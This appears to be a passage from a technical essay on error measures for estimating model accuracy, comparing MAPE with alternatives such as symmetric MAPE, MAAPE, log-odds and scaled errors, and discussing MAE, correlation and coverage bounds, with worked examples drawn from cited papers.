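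The same calculation is much less reassuring for ATC's MAPE of 84% on OfficeHome-Product. If the errors had the same shape, halving every estimate would cut the MAPE to about 59%. ATC's actual errors may have a different shape, but when MAPE is this high, a method can reduce it more by lowering its estimates than by making many real improvements. The reply therefore fails for weak models and large shifts, where people most need to know which estimator to trust.

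The metric still rewards slightly low estimates when a weak model's long-run accuracy is known exactly, because measured accuracy varies from test to test. Suppose that accuracy is 2%. On a 500-question test, the estimate with the lowest expected APE is 1.8%, leaving aside the small chance of a zero score. The difference is tiny, but someone who tunes estimates against many such tests will build it into them as if it were a fact about the models.

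### Whether a low estimate is the safe one

A low estimate of accuracy often seems prudent. A hospital that expects 70% from a classifier with a true accuracy of 80% may label extra scans or keep a doctor involved longer than necessary. These precautions cost money, and the hospital may reject a useful tool, but it is unlikely to trust a bad one. Someone mainly worried about overconfidence might therefore accept the bias, but MAPE is a poor way to get a safety margin. The size of the margin depends on the estimator's relative uncertainty, not on how much harm a mistake would cause.

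When the quantity being predicted is a failure rate, this bias favors estimates that make a system look safer than it is. Suppose a system's failure rate is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%. The estimate with the lowest expected APE is 0.1%, or 10 failures in 10,000 uses. The average of the three possible rates is 3.7%, or 370 failures. The bias also tends to be largest for failure rates, because they are often small and uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

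Accuracy and error rate describe the same results, but the estimate that minimises expected MAPE can depend on which of them is used. If the true accuracy is equally likely to be 10%, 50% or 90%, the estimate with the lowest expected MAPE is 10% accuracy when MAPE is computed on accuracy, but 90% accuracy (a 10% error rate) when it is computed on the error rate.

A low accuracy estimate is not always cautious. If a benchmark measures a harmful skill, such as breaking into computer networks, an estimate that is too low makes a planned model look safer than it will be.

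## Other ways to measure relative error

Forecasters have proposed many replacements for MAPE. Most keep the idea that a 5-point error matters more at 10% accuracy than at 80%, but they combine errors differently or divide them by something else. An invented example with two estimators and four models shows how much the choice matters. Estimator A overestimates every accuracy by 5 percentage points, and estimator B underestimates every accuracy by 20% of its true value.

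| True accuracy | A's estimate | A's APE | B's estimate | B's APE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85% | 6.25% | 64% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| 10% | 15% | 50% | 8% | 20% |
| 2% | 7% | 250% | 1.6% | 20% |

A has the lower MAE (5.0 points against 7.1), but B has the lower MAPE (20% against 79%) because A's error on the weakest model is so large.

The next table gives the results for MAPE and seven alternatives. In the formulas, y is the true accuracy, ŷ the estimate and e the absolute error. The odds are the number of right answers per wrong answer, so the odds at 80% accuracy are 4.

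| Measure | Formula | Range | Truth zero, estimate above zero | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE | mean of e/y | no upper limit | infinite | 79% | 20% |
| Median APE | median of e/y | no upper limit | infinite for that case, but the median can stay finite | 30% | 20% |
| WAPE | sum of e / sum of y | no upper limit | finite unless every truth is zero | 14% | 20% |
| Symmetric MAPE | mean of 2e/(ŷ + y) | 0 to 200% | 200% | 42% | 22% |
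| MAAPE | mean of arctan(e/y) | 0 to 1.57 | 1.57 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Absolute log ratio | mean size of ln(ŷ/y) | no upper limit | infinite | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Absolute log-odds difference | mean size of ln(odds of ŷ / odds of y) | no upper limit | infinite | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Within a factor of two | share of cases with y/2 ≤ ŷ ≤ 2y | 0 to 100%, higher is better | counts as a miss | 75% | 100% |

A does better only on WAPE. All the other measures favour B, but by very different margins.

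### Medians, geometric means and pooled errors

A's median APE is 30%, halfway between its errors of 10% and 50%, so the size of its 250% error has no effect. *Forecast Error Measures* (Davydenko and Fildes, 2016) cites studies in which experts' adjustments to a computer's sales forecasts improved the median APE but made MAPE worse. This can happen if most adjustments help a little and a few are badly wrong.

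The geometric mean of the APEs is a compromise that uses every error but gives less weight to extreme ones. It is 29.7% for A and 20% for B. Davydenko and Fildes credit it with solving both the problem of extreme percentages and MAPE's unequal treatment of high and low forecasts. It does so by removing the true values from the comparison, since both estimators' geometric means contain the same product of true accuracies, which cancels when one is divided by the other. It therefore ranks A and B in the same order as the geometric mean of the errors in points, which is 5.0 for A and 3.4 for B.

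The geometric mean also gives too much weight to occasional near-perfect estimates. A single exact estimate makes it zero, however bad the others are. In an example by Davydenko and Fildes, two methods have equal error variance, but one has more very small and very large errors. The geometric mean of that method's errors is 0.69 times the other's, so it looks about 30% better.

WAPE (weighted absolute percentage error) divides the sum of the absolute errors by the sum of the true accuracies. A's errors add up to 20 points, B's to 28.4, and the true accuracies to 142, so WAPE is 14% for A and 20% for B. Dividing each MAE by the average true accuracy, 35.5%, gives the same results, so WAPE always ranks estimators as MAE does on the same cases. WAPE is also an average of APEs weighted by true accuracy, in which the 80% model has 40 times the weight of the 2% model.

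Small denominators are a problem again if a study computes WAPE for each dataset and then averages the results. An MAE of 5 points is a WAPE of about 6% on a dataset where the models average 80% accuracy, but 250% on one where they average 2%. Davydenko and Fildes found this kind of problem in 412 sales series from a consumer-goods manufacturer, where dividing the errors by each product's average sales still produced some extreme values.

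### Symmetric MAPE

With symmetric MAPE, the largest possible error is 200%, and A's estimate for the weakest model counts as 111% instead of 250%. (Some papers divide by the sum of estimate and truth instead of their average, which halves the result.)

The asymmetry that Goodwin and Lawton pointed out follows directly from the formula. An overestimate by e makes the denominator larger and an underestimate by e makes it smaller:

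overestimate: 2e/(2y + e)

underestimate: 2e/(2y − e)

The underestimate always has the larger error, and the gap widens as e grows. For a true accuracy of 50%:

| Miss | Error if the estimate is too high | Error if the estimate is too low |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 9.5% | 10.5% |
| 25 points | 40% | 66.7% |
| 50 points | 66.7% | 200% |

Goodwin and Lawton also found that symmetric MAPE doesn't always rise with the absolute error. For example, if the true accuracy is 50%, an estimate of 100% is 50 points too high and has a symmetric percentage error of 66.7%, while an estimate of 20% is only 30 points too low but has an error of 86%.

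Symmetric MAPE gives the same error to overestimates and underestimates by the same factor. Estimates of twice and half the true accuracy both have an error of 66.7%, while MAPE gives 100% and 50%. This is an improvement for weak models if both kinds of error do equal harm.

It behaves much worse when the true accuracy is zero, because the formula becomes 2ŷ/ŷ, which is 200% for every estimate above zero. An estimator that predicts 0.1% then gets the same error as one that predicts 90%.

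Kolassa points out that when true values of zero are common enough, a forecast of zero gives the lowest expected symmetric MAPE, and concludes that the measure is "either unnecessary or dangerous". The same problem can occur with accuracy on a short test. A model that solves 1% of problems in the long run has a 61% chance of scoring zero on 50 questions. If a correct estimate of zero counts as no error, always predicting zero for this model gives an expected symmetric MAPE of 79%, while predicting its long-run accuracy of 1% gives 152%.

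Another problem is that difference of confidences can produce negative estimates. These can make the denominator negative, and therefore the "absolute" error too, as Hyndman and Koehler observe in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*. A later definition by Chen and Yang, which Hyndman gives on Hyndsight, uses absolute values in the denominator. With that definition, every negative estimate of a positive accuracy has an error of 200%, whether the estimate is −1% or −30%.

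For accuracies and estimates between 0 and 1, symmetric MAPE prevents a single case from adding thousands of percentage points to the total, so Davydenko and Fildes go too far when they write that it solves none of MAPE's problems.

### Limiting large errors with the arctangent

MAAPE (mean arctangent absolute percentage error) applies the arctangent function to each APE before averaging. The arctangent of a small number is almost the number itself, so an APE of 10% becomes 0.0997. As the number grows, its arctangent approaches π/2, or about 1.57, so A's 250% error becomes 1.19 and an error of 2,500% would become only 1.53.

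Lei, Shehabi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable Machine Learning Models for Predicting Data Center Server Power*, report MAAPE alongside MAPE because MAPE has problems near zero. They predict, among other quantities, the work a server does per watt, which is zero when the server is idle. Their best models had errors below about 10% on both measures for servers of existing types. For servers released more than two years after the training data ended, the average MAAPE rose above 20%. The two measures are still nearly the same at this level, since an APE of 20% becomes 0.197.

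The limit keeps a few extreme cases from dominating the average, but it also hides how extreme they are. If the true accuracy is 0.1%, estimates of 10% and 90% have errors of 1.561 and 1.570, although only the second estimate would persuade anyone to use the model. MAAPE also keeps some of MAPE's asymmetry, because the error for an underestimate can't exceed arctan(1), or 0.79, while the error for an overestimate can reach almost twice that.

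*A Symmetric Relative-Error Loss Function for Intermittent Multiscale Signal Modelling* combines several of these ideas in a symmetric arctangent measure that squares the errors. The measure is a loss for training models, designed partly to fix a problem with MAPE, whose slope doesn't shrink as a prediction approaches the true value. This can make it hard for training to converge, but it doesn't matter when MAPE is only used to evaluate predictions.

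### Logarithms of ratios and odds

Tofallis recommends the logarithm of the ratio of the prediction to the true value. Its absolute value is 0.69 whether an estimate is twice or half the true accuracy. Exponentiating a method's average gives the factor by which its estimates are typically off, which is 1.57 for A (average 0.45) and 1.25 for B (average 0.22).

Symmetric MAPE is closely related to the log ratio. If the larger of the predicted and actual values is k times the smaller, the log ratio is ln k and symmetric MAPE is 2(k − 1)/(k + 1). These are almost equal at k = 1.25, but at k = 100 the log ratio is 4.6 and symmetric MAPE is 1.96. Because symmetric MAPE can't exceed 2, the log ratio is better at distinguishing large errors from very large ones.

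However, zeros are an even bigger problem for the log ratio than for MAPE. The log ratio is infinite when only one of the true accuracy and the estimate is zero, and undefined when both are. An estimator that always predicts zero therefore gets an infinite error instead of MAPE's 100%. That is arguably fair, but a single estimate rounded down to zero can also make the error infinite. The log ratio also doesn't remove the noise in measured accuracies. For a model with 2% accuracy and a test of 500 questions, even a perfect estimator has an average absolute log ratio of roughly 0.25.

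The result still depends on whether the study uses accuracy or error rate. On error rates, A's average absolute log ratio is 0.13 and B's is 0.20, so A is now the better estimator. Log-odds avoid this because switching from accuracy to error rate only turns the odds upside down. For any estimate, the absolute log-odds difference is exactly the sum of the other two measures:

| | Log ratio of accuracies | Log ratio of error rates | Log-odds difference |
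|---|---|---|---|
| Estimator A | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| Estimator B | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 |

Log-odds are a good choice when a study includes both very weak and very strong models and small differences matter at both ends. Going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy changes the log-odds by 2.3, about the same as going from 1% to 9%. However, few people have an intuition for these units, and log-odds are undefined when the true accuracy is 100%, as well as when it is zero.

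A common repair is to add half a right answer and half a wrong answer to the test results before calculating the odds. A model with no right answers on 50 questions then has odds of 0.5 to 50.5, and an estimate of 2% differs from this by 0.72 in log odds. With no right answers on 500 questions, the same estimate differs by 3.0. The difference should be larger because 500 failures are much stronger evidence against an accuracy of 2%. The fixed constants that software adds to MAPE's denominator don't depend on the length of the test.

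### Counting estimates within a factor of two

The share of estimates within a factor of two of the truth is easy to understand, and no single case can dominate it. Molakalapalli, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *How Long Will My Language Model Run?*, report it beside MAPE. They asked language models to predict running times from a written description of a computing job, either with no examples or with five examples of other jobs and their times. They compared the answers with simple baselines, one of which always gives the median time from past jobs. On 165 text-generation jobs, the two measures disagree about whether the examples helped:

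| Predictor | MAPE | Within a factor of two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, no examples | 93.9% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, five examples | 153.9% | 48% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, no examples | 91.7% | 2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, five examples | 136.5% | 45% |
| Median of past jobs | 150.2% | 43% |

Both models had a lower MAPE without examples than with them, and without examples both beat the median baseline. Yet almost none of those predictions were roughly right. The models probably predicted times far too close to zero, which limits the error to 100% per prediction. On a separate set of 16 jobs, the same two models without examples underestimated the time by 90% and 99% on average. This is a real example of MAPE favoring low estimates, and counting the predictions within a factor of two exposes the problem.

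One weakness of the count is that it gives B a perfect 100%, and would give the same score to an estimator that was 49% too low for every model. It is also very easy to meet for strong models, because a prediction of 100% is within a factor of two whenever the true accuracy is at least 50%. For a model with 2% accuracy, the estimate must be between 1% and 4%. If the test has only 50 questions, the measured accuracy is so noisy that a perfect estimate of 2% falls within a factor of two of it just 56% of the time.

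Davydenko and Fildes discuss another measure, the share of cases in which one method is closer to the true value than the other. A and B tie on this measure because A is closer for the two stronger models and B is closer for the two weaker ones. The measure ignores how much closer each method is.

### Which measures still reward low estimates

Some of these measures remove the reward for low estimates and others only make extreme errors less visible. Suppose again that a model's true accuracy is equally likely to be 10%, 50% or 90%. The best single estimate depends on the measure:

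| Measure | Best estimate |
|---|---|
| MAPE | 10% |
| MAAPE | 10% |
| Symmetric MAPE | 50% |
| WAPE, over many such models | 50% |
| Absolute log ratio | 50% |
| Absolute log-odds difference | 50% |
| Median APE | 64% |
| Within a factor of two | anything from 45% to 100% |

MAAPE limits each error but still divides by the true accuracy, so the lowest of the three values remains the best estimate. Researchers who switch to MAAPE to handle zeros therefore keep much of MAPE's bias. With the absolute log ratio or the absolute log-odds difference, the median is the best estimate for any distribution of true accuracies without zeros or ones. If the log ratios are squared instead, the best estimate is the geometric mean, which is 36% here.

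The median APE has the opposite bias in this example. It depends only on the half of the cases with the smallest errors, so the best strategy is to ignore the 10% case and choose a value between the other two.

### Dividing by the error of a baseline

Another approach, used in MASE (mean absolute scaled error), is to divide by the error of a simple baseline. In Hyndman and Koehler's original version, the baseline is the "naive" forecast, which repeats the latest value. The denominator is therefore the average absolute change from one past value to the next, and a MASE of 2 means that the errors are, on average, twice as large as those changes. True values of zero cause no problem, because the denominator is zero only if the past values never changed. Hyndman and Koehler considered MASE the best available measure.

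Performance estimators have no direct counterpart to this baseline because a collection of models and test sets, unlike monthly sales, usually has no order or history. The nearest equivalent under distribution shift is to assume that a model's accuracy on new data is the same as on the validation data. The baseline's error is then the size of the drop in accuracy. If a shift hardly changes the accuracy, this error is close to zero, and dividing by it can give even a good estimate a very large scaled error.

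Another option is to divide each estimator's MAE by the MAE of a baseline that always predicts the average accuracy of all the models. In the example, this baseline predicts 35.5% and misses by 29.5 points on average, so the scaled errors are 0.17 for A and 0.24 for B. Dividing both by the same number can't change the ranking, so this is again MAE in other units, but it shows that both estimators are much better than ignoring the differences between models.

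Garg and colleagues used average confidence as the baseline in a chart that puts several datasets on one scale. Their table of errors in points shows what the scaling hides. These are the results for three kinds of shift after temperature scaling, for the version of ATC that uses the entropy of the model's predictions:

| Shift | Average confidence | ATC | ATC, scaled | Naive agreement | Naive agreement, scaled |
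|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 2.38 points | 1.59 points | 0.67 | 17.87 points | 7.51 |
| Re-collected ImageNet photographs | 6.02 points | 0.80 points | 0.13 | 6.23 points | 1.03 |
| Nonliving-26, unfamiliar kinds of object | 29.87 points | 18.26 points | 0.61 | 29.56 points | 0.99 |

ATC's scaled error is slightly lower on Nonliving-26 than on the Amazon reviews, even though its estimate is off by 18 points on Nonliving-26 and 1.6 on the reviews. Researchers can use scaled error to see whether a method improves on the baseline, but users can't use it to judge whether an estimate is good enough to rely on. Naive agreement has a scaled error of 7.51 on the reviews mainly because the baseline's error is very small there. A small denominator can therefore dominate the average, as it does with MAPE.

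The baseline also needs a precise definition. On fMoW-WILDS, the set of satellite images, temperature scaling reduces ATC's error from 3.02 to 2.72 points, but it reduces the error of average confidence much more, from 33.53 to 12.84 points. ATC's scaled error, which is its error divided by the error of average confidence, therefore rises from 0.09 to 0.21 even though its estimates improve.

Averaging the ratios can also favor whichever method is the baseline. Suppose a method has half the baseline's error on one dataset and twice the baseline's error on another. Davydenko and Fildes point out that the average ratio is 1.25, so the method looks worse than the baseline. If the two swap roles, the average is still 1.25, and the original baseline looks worse. They recommend a geometric mean of the ratios, which is 1 in both cases. For naive agreement on the three shifts above, the geometric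 mean is 2.0 and the arithmetic mean is 3.2.

A small labelled sample can be a more useful baseline, because a user would probably label a few examples otherwise. In *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) tested a method that combines a few labelled examples with 1,000 unlabelled ones from the same source. They divided its error by the error from the labelled examples alone. The method's errors in estimating accuracy were 5.6 times smaller than the baseline's with 20 labelled examples, 3.0 times smaller with 50, and 1.6 times smaller with 100. Both improved with more labels, but the baseline improved faster.

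Scaled errors of this kind can be converted into an equivalent number of labels. The sampling error of an accuracy shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so a scaled error of 0.2 with 20 labels is about the error expected from 500 labels alone. The researchers report a similar figure, the effective sample size, for estimates of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. With 20 labels, their method had an average effective sample size of 539, compared with 110 for the next best method. They also give errors in points, which is helpful because a few rival methods had scaled errors too large to fit on their chart. Their method's accuracy estimates were off by 1.5 points on average, and the closest rival's by 3.4.

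A study can also divide each miss by the standard error of the measured accuracy on the test set. With 500 questions per model, A misses by 4.2 standard errors on average and B by 3.9, while a perfect estimator would miss by about 0.8. This accounts for noise, which MAPE ignores. But a test with four times as many questions would double the scores of A and B for the same misses in points, so results from tests of different lengths aren't comparable. If the study calculates the standard error from the measured accuracy, a score of zero also causes division by zero, as it does with MAPE.

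### Deciding how much size should count

Dividing by the standard error is a compromise between MAE and MAPE. For weak models, the standard error is roughly proportional to the square root of the accuracy, so small values have less influence than under MAPE but more than under MAE. Coleman (2025), in *Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions*, describes a whole family of such compromises. The paper grew out of work at the US Census Bureau on quantities such as the populations of different areas. The loss for each area is

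e^p × y^q

where e is the absolute error and y the true value. MAE has p = 1 and q = 0, and MAPE has p = 1 and q = −1. Coleman requires p + q to be greater than zero, so that the same percentage error counts more in a large area than in a small one. MAPE fails this condition because a 2% error counts the same for a village and a city.

Coleman compares MAPE with the loss that has p = 2 and q = −1, which divides the squared error by the true value. This loss comes from the Webster–Sainte-Laguë method of allocating seats in a legislature. The comparison uses three invented sets of predictions for six areas with true values from 100 to 100,000.

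| Scenario | Errors | MAPE | Size-weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% in every area | 2.00% | 11.1 |
| 2 | 1% in the five largest areas, 10% in the smallest | 2.50% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 3% in the largest area, 1.7% in the next four, 2% in the smallest | 1.97% | 18.2 |

The two measures rank the scenarios in opposite orders. Scenario 2 is the worst by MAPE because the error in the smallest area rises from 2 people to 10, even though the error in the largest area falls from 2,000 to 1,000. Scenario 3 is the best by MAPE, although it misses by 3,000 people in the largest area.

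Coleman chose the numbers to make this point, so they show only that a complete reversal is possible. MAPE also separates scenarios 1 and 3 by only 0.03 percentage points. But the reversal doesn't depend on squaring the errors. Coleman mentions a loss with p = 1 and q = −1/2, apparently proposed for the Census Bureau's estimates of poverty in small areas. It gives 2.5, 1.4 and 2.8, the same order as the size-weighted loss and WAPE.

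The argument for giving more weight to large values is weaker for accuracies than for populations. An error in the estimate for a populous area affects more people, but a model with 80% accuracy may have fewer users than one with 10%. To reflect the consequences of bad estimates, the measure could weight each model by how much people will use it or by how harmful a wrong decision about it would be.

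The formula is still useful because it shows how strongly a result depends on the treatment of small values. In the four-model example with p = 1, estimator A has the lower error when q is 0 (MAE), B has the lower error when q is −1 (MAPE), and they tie when q is about −0.25. B is therefore better over most of that range, but someone who cares nearly as much about a percentage point of error at 80% accuracy as at 2% should prefer A.

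Coleman suggests asking a decision-maker to rate how acceptable various errors would be at various true values, then choosing p and q to fit the ratings. People with different needs may give very different ratings, so no single measure will suit everyone. Coleman would leave the choice of p and q to someone with no stake in the result, because forecasters could choose the ones that make their own predictions look best.

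## Absolute error, correlation, coverage and correct decisions

Researchers who predict accuracy on unlabelled data usually report mean absolute error (MAE), which gives every percentage point the same weight. Some also check whether the estimates rise and fall with the true accuracy, or how often they are too high. A few people who forecast benchmark scores check whether the forecasts lead to the right choice. These measures often rank estimators differently, because an estimator can be good for one purpose and useless for another.

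### Absolute error in recent papers

*ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) estimates accuracy from a classifier's logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. The method learns reference points, called anchors, from labelled validation examples. Each anchor raises or lowers the predicted chance that the classifier is right on examples with similar logits, and the estimated accuracy is the average of these chances over the new data. Liu and colleagues tested the method on a network of scientific papers, with test sets from different years. Its MAE averaged 1.3 points over four kinds of classifier, compared with 3.7 for difference of confidences, the best of the older methods.

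MOVAL, the method in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, adjusts confidence separately for each class. A classifier trained mostly on a few common classes tends to be overconfident when it predicts those and underconfident when it predicts rare ones, and a single adjustment for all classes can't correct both. The final version averages several such estimates. Over three image-classification tasks, its MAE was 3.1 points, compared with 4.9 for what the researchers call the best-performing existing method. The gain may be smaller, because ordinary ATC had an MAE of 4.4 points in another comparison in the same paper.

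Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, report an MAE of 11.9 points, down from 15.3 for the method they set out to improve. Their method produces a lower bound on accuracy, which is supposed to fall below the true value, so its MAE makes it look far worse than the other two.

MAEs from different papers are hard to compare because the data differ so much. All three papers test ATC, and its MAE is 6.6 points in Mishra and Liu's main comparison, 4.4 in the MOVAL paper and 25.3 on the network of scientific papers. Even within Liu and colleagues' image tests, it ranges from 0.75 points on ImageNetV2 to 41.6 on photographs of office objects. An MAE of 5 points could be excellent on one dataset and poor on another, so it should be compared with another method's MAE on the same data.

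How a study averages its cases also matters. The MOVAL classification tests cover 190 artificial corruptions of two photograph collections and seven skin-lesion datasets from different institutions, for a total of 197 shifts. The researchers weight the three tasks equally, so each skin-lesion dataset counts about 14 times as much as each corruption. That seems right, since 95 corruptions of the same photographs vary much less than data from 95 hospitals would.

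A method with a low MAE for accuracy can also make large errors on particular classes. MOVAL's estimates of sensitivity, the share of a class's examples that the classifier correctly identifies, have an MAE of 15.8 points, about five times its MAE for accuracy. If 95% of scans are healthy, a classifier that labels every scan healthy is 95% accurate but detects no disease. A doctor who wants to know how many cancers the classifier will miss needs an estimate of sensitivity, and a 3-point MAE for accuracy is no evidence that this estimate is good.

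### A small miss on a weak model

An error of 2 percentage points would be a good result in any of these papers, but for a model with 2% accuracy it means an estimate of either 4%, double the true accuracy, or 0%.

An invented example with three weak models and one strong one shows how much a low MAE can hide:

| True accuracy | Estimate | Absolute error | APE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 2 points | 200% |
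| 2% | 2% | 0 points | 0% |
| 3% | 1% | 2 points | 67% |
| 80% | 80% | 0 points | 0% |
| **Average** | | **1 point** | **67%** |

The estimates put the three weak models in reverse order, so anyone using them to choose among those three would pick the worst, even though the MAE is only 1 point. The MAPE of 67% indicates a problem but doesn't identify it.

Reporting separate MAEs for weak and strong models would reveal the problem. Here the MAE would be zero for the strong model and 1.3 points for the three weak ones, which is about two-thirds of their average accuracy of 2%.

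### Forecasting studies that report both

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* reports absolute and relative error for the same forecasts, which makes it possible to see what the choice changes. The researchers fitted two kinds of curve to language models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and used them to predict the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much. One curve is their power law. The other is a "broken" power law, which has more parameters and allows the slope to change once. These are five of the 12 benchmarks:

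| Benchmark | Power law, MAE | Broken power law, MAE | Power law, relative error | Broken power law, relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.5 points | 0.5 points | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 1.9 points | 5.6 points | 2.4% | 7.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 5.6 points | 8.1 points | 9.7% | 13.9% |
| WebQS (factual questions) | 1.7 points | 0.3 points | 7.3% | 1.5% |
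| LBPP (programming) | 1.5 points | 0.7 points | 13.4% | 6.7% |
| **Average of all 12** | **2.0 points** | **2.5 points** | **4.7%** | **5.0%** |

The two measures agree on which curve is better on all 12 benchmarks, and each curve is better on six. This agreement is expected because both curves predict the accuracies of the same few models, and those accuracies are similar on a given benchmark. Dividing both curves' errors by similar numbers rarely changes which is smaller.

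Averaging across benchmarks is different, since their accuracies vary widely. The power law's average error is 20% lower than the broken power law's in points, but only 5% lower in relative terms. Most of this change comes from LBPP. Dividing the MAE on LBPP by the relative error suggests that the large models solve only about 10% of its problems, so the power law's error of 1.5 points becomes 13.4%. LBPP accounts for 6% of the power law's total absolute error and 24% of its total relative error. Without LBPP, the power law's average relative error is 18% lower than the broken power law's, close to its lead in points.

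The choice of measure also changes which benchmark looks hardest to predict. The power law has its largest absolute error on GSM8K and its largest relative error on LBPP. Someone who reads only the relative errors might conclude that programming scores are unusually hard to predict, even though the power law's error on LBPP is 1.5 points, which is below its average.

The researchers also tested two-step methods, which first predict a model's loss and then convert it to accuracy. A straight-line conversion has an MAE of 4.4 points and a relative error of 6.7%, while an S-shaped conversion has 4.7 points and 6.4%. The two measures rank the conversions differently, but the differences are tiny compared with the variation between benchmarks, so neither measure is a good reason to prefer one conversion. Predicting accuracy directly is clearly better on both measures, with errors of 1.5 points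 and 2.0% for the power law in this comparison.

Forecasters sometimes want to know only whether a forecast succeeded. The same researchers ask how much training compute each curve needs before its error falls below a given rate. How strict such a limit is depends heavily on the error measure. A limit of 10% relative error would allow a miss of half a percentage point when the true accuracy is 5%, and a miss of 8 points when it is 80%. A limit of 2 percentage points would allow estimates of both 3.9% and zero for a model with 2% accuracy.

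Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, checked whether the choice of metric mattered for their comparison. Their method predicts the scores of a family's larger models from its smallest model and from the scores of other families. It assumes that a few underlying skills, such as reasoning and following instructions, determine the scores on all benchmarks. It also assumes that the number of parameters and the amount of training data affect each skill in the same way in every family, and that only the starting level differs. They held out all but the smallest model of one family at a time and predicted the held-out models' scores on 12 benchmarks taken from two versions of a public leaderboard.

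Their main results are in MAE, and an appendix repeats them in MAPE. They call the two sets of results "qualitatively similar", and their method has the best predictions by MAPE on both leaderboards. The results probably agree partly because many of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, so guessing keeps the scores well above zero. This agreement is reassuring about which method is best, but the margins can still differ, and a single low-scoring benchmark can change them a lot, as LBPP shows.

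### Correlation and what it ignores

Some methods produce a number that isn't an accuracy. AutoEval, for example, measures the distance between the old data and the new data. A larger distance usually goes with lower accuracy, but the two are on different scales, so the difference between them isn't a prediction error. Converting the distance into an accuracy requires another model, fitted to test sets with known accuracies. Without that model, researchers can't calculate MAE or MAPE, so they check how strongly the number correlates with the true accuracy.

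The usual measure is the Pearson correlation. It is 1 if a plot of the estimates against the true accuracies is a rising straight line, 0 if there is no linear trend, and −1 if the plot is a falling straight line. The line's height and steepness don't affect the correlation, so an estimator that is 20 points too high for every model has a correlation of 1, and so does one that halves every accuracy.

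R² can mean several things. In the ALine papers, it measures how well the best straight line fits a set of points. Liu and colleagues instead measure how close the estimates are to the true accuracies themselves:

R² = 1 − (sum of (ŷ − y)²) / (sum of (y − average y)²)

This version of R² is 1 only if every estimate is exact. It is 0 for an estimator that always predicts the average true accuracy, and can be far below 0 for a worse one. A constant error of 20 points lowers this R² greatly but leaves the Pearson correlation at 1.

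Liu and colleagues report both on the network of scientific papers, and the results for two of their four classifiers could hardly be more different:

| Classifier | Estimator | MAE | Pearson correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | Average confidence | 1.3 points | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| GraphSAGE | ATC | 25.3 points | 0.98 | −48.32 |
| GraphSAGE | ALSA | 1.1 points | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| GIN | Average confidence | 30.1 points | 0.85 | −162.85 |
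| GIN | Difference of confidences | 5.9 points | 0.85 | −6.40 |
| GIN | ALSA | 2.1 points | 0.46 | −0.32 |

For GraphSAGE, ATC and ALSA have the same correlation, although ATC's error is 25 points and ALSA's is 1. For GIN, ALSA has by far the smallest errors but a much lower correlation than the other two. Liu and colleagues write that their method consistently has high correlations, but its average correlation over the four classifiers is 0.85, which ranks fifth of the seven methods they tested, even though it ranks first by MAE.

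The strange GIN result comes from how little the true accuracies varied. An R² of −162.85 means that the average squared error is about 164 times the variance of the true accuracies, so the typical error is about 13 times their standard deviation. If average confidence missed by about 30 points every year, that standard deviation was only about 2.3 points. ALSA's errors are nearly as large as the differences it would have to detect, so its estimates don't track them well. Its negative R² means that predicting the average accuracy for every year would have given a lower squared error. (That average isn't available to a user without labels.)

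Correlation depends on the spread of the true accuracies even if the estimator's errors stay the same. Suppose the estimates are right on average, and their errors have a standard deviation of 3 points and no connection to the true accuracy. If s is the standard deviation of the true accuracies, the correlation is

s / √(s² + 3²)

The correlation is 0.99 if the standard deviation of the accuracies is 20 points, 0.71 if it is 3 points, and 0.32 if it is 1 point. A researcher can therefore raise the correlation without improving the estimator by adding some very weak and very strong models to the test.

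Adding one very strong model is often enough to make the Pearson correlation high. In the example with true accuracies of 1%, 2%, 3% and 80%, the estimates reverse the order of the three weak models, but the Pearson correlation is 0.999 because the strong model is so far from the others. The Spearman correlation, which uses the ranks of the accuracies and estimates instead of their values, is only 0.2. It is the better choice if the order matters, and converting a method's raw scores doesn't change it if the conversion preserves their order.

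A high correlation suggests that an estimator's output could be corrected to be accurate, given some labels. For GraphSAGE, the figures imply that the true accuracies have a standard deviation of roughly 3.6 points. With a correlation of 0.98, the best straight-line correction of ATC's estimates would leave a typical error of about 0.7 points, slightly less than ALSA's. But fitting that line requires labelled test sets from several years, which users of these estimators don't have.

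Researchers also use R² to describe how closely a curve fits the small models used to fit it, but this does not test its forecasts. In the comparison of direct and two-step methods, the broken power law fits the smaller models slightly better than the plain power law, with an R² of 0.993 against 0.986, but its forecasts for the larger models are worse, with an MAE of 2.0 points against 1.5.

### Coverage and the size of overestimates

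MAE penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, which doesn't suit a hospital that mainly wants to avoid trusting a bad classifier. Some methods therefore give a lower bound on accuracy. Coverage is the share of cases in which this bound is at or below the true accuracy.

Rosenfeld and Garg's 2023 method, Dis² (short for disagreement discrepancy), finds a bound by looking for trouble. It trains a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the original one on the old data and disagree with it as much as possible on the new data. If the critic can disagree on many new inputs while staying faithful to the old ones, the old data leave room for the original classifier to be wrong on those inputs. The bound is

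accuracy on old data − (disagreement on new data − disagreement on old data) − allowance for sampling

The allowance is √((n₁ + 4n₂) ln(1/δ) / (2n₁n₂)), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of old and new examples and δ is the permitted chance of failure. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of the old data, and its critic disagrees with it on 2% of the old data and 20% of the new. With 10,000 examples of each and δ = 1%, the allowance is 3.4 points, and the bound is 90 − 18 − 3.4 = 68.6%. With 1,000 examples of each, the allowance grows to 10.7 points.

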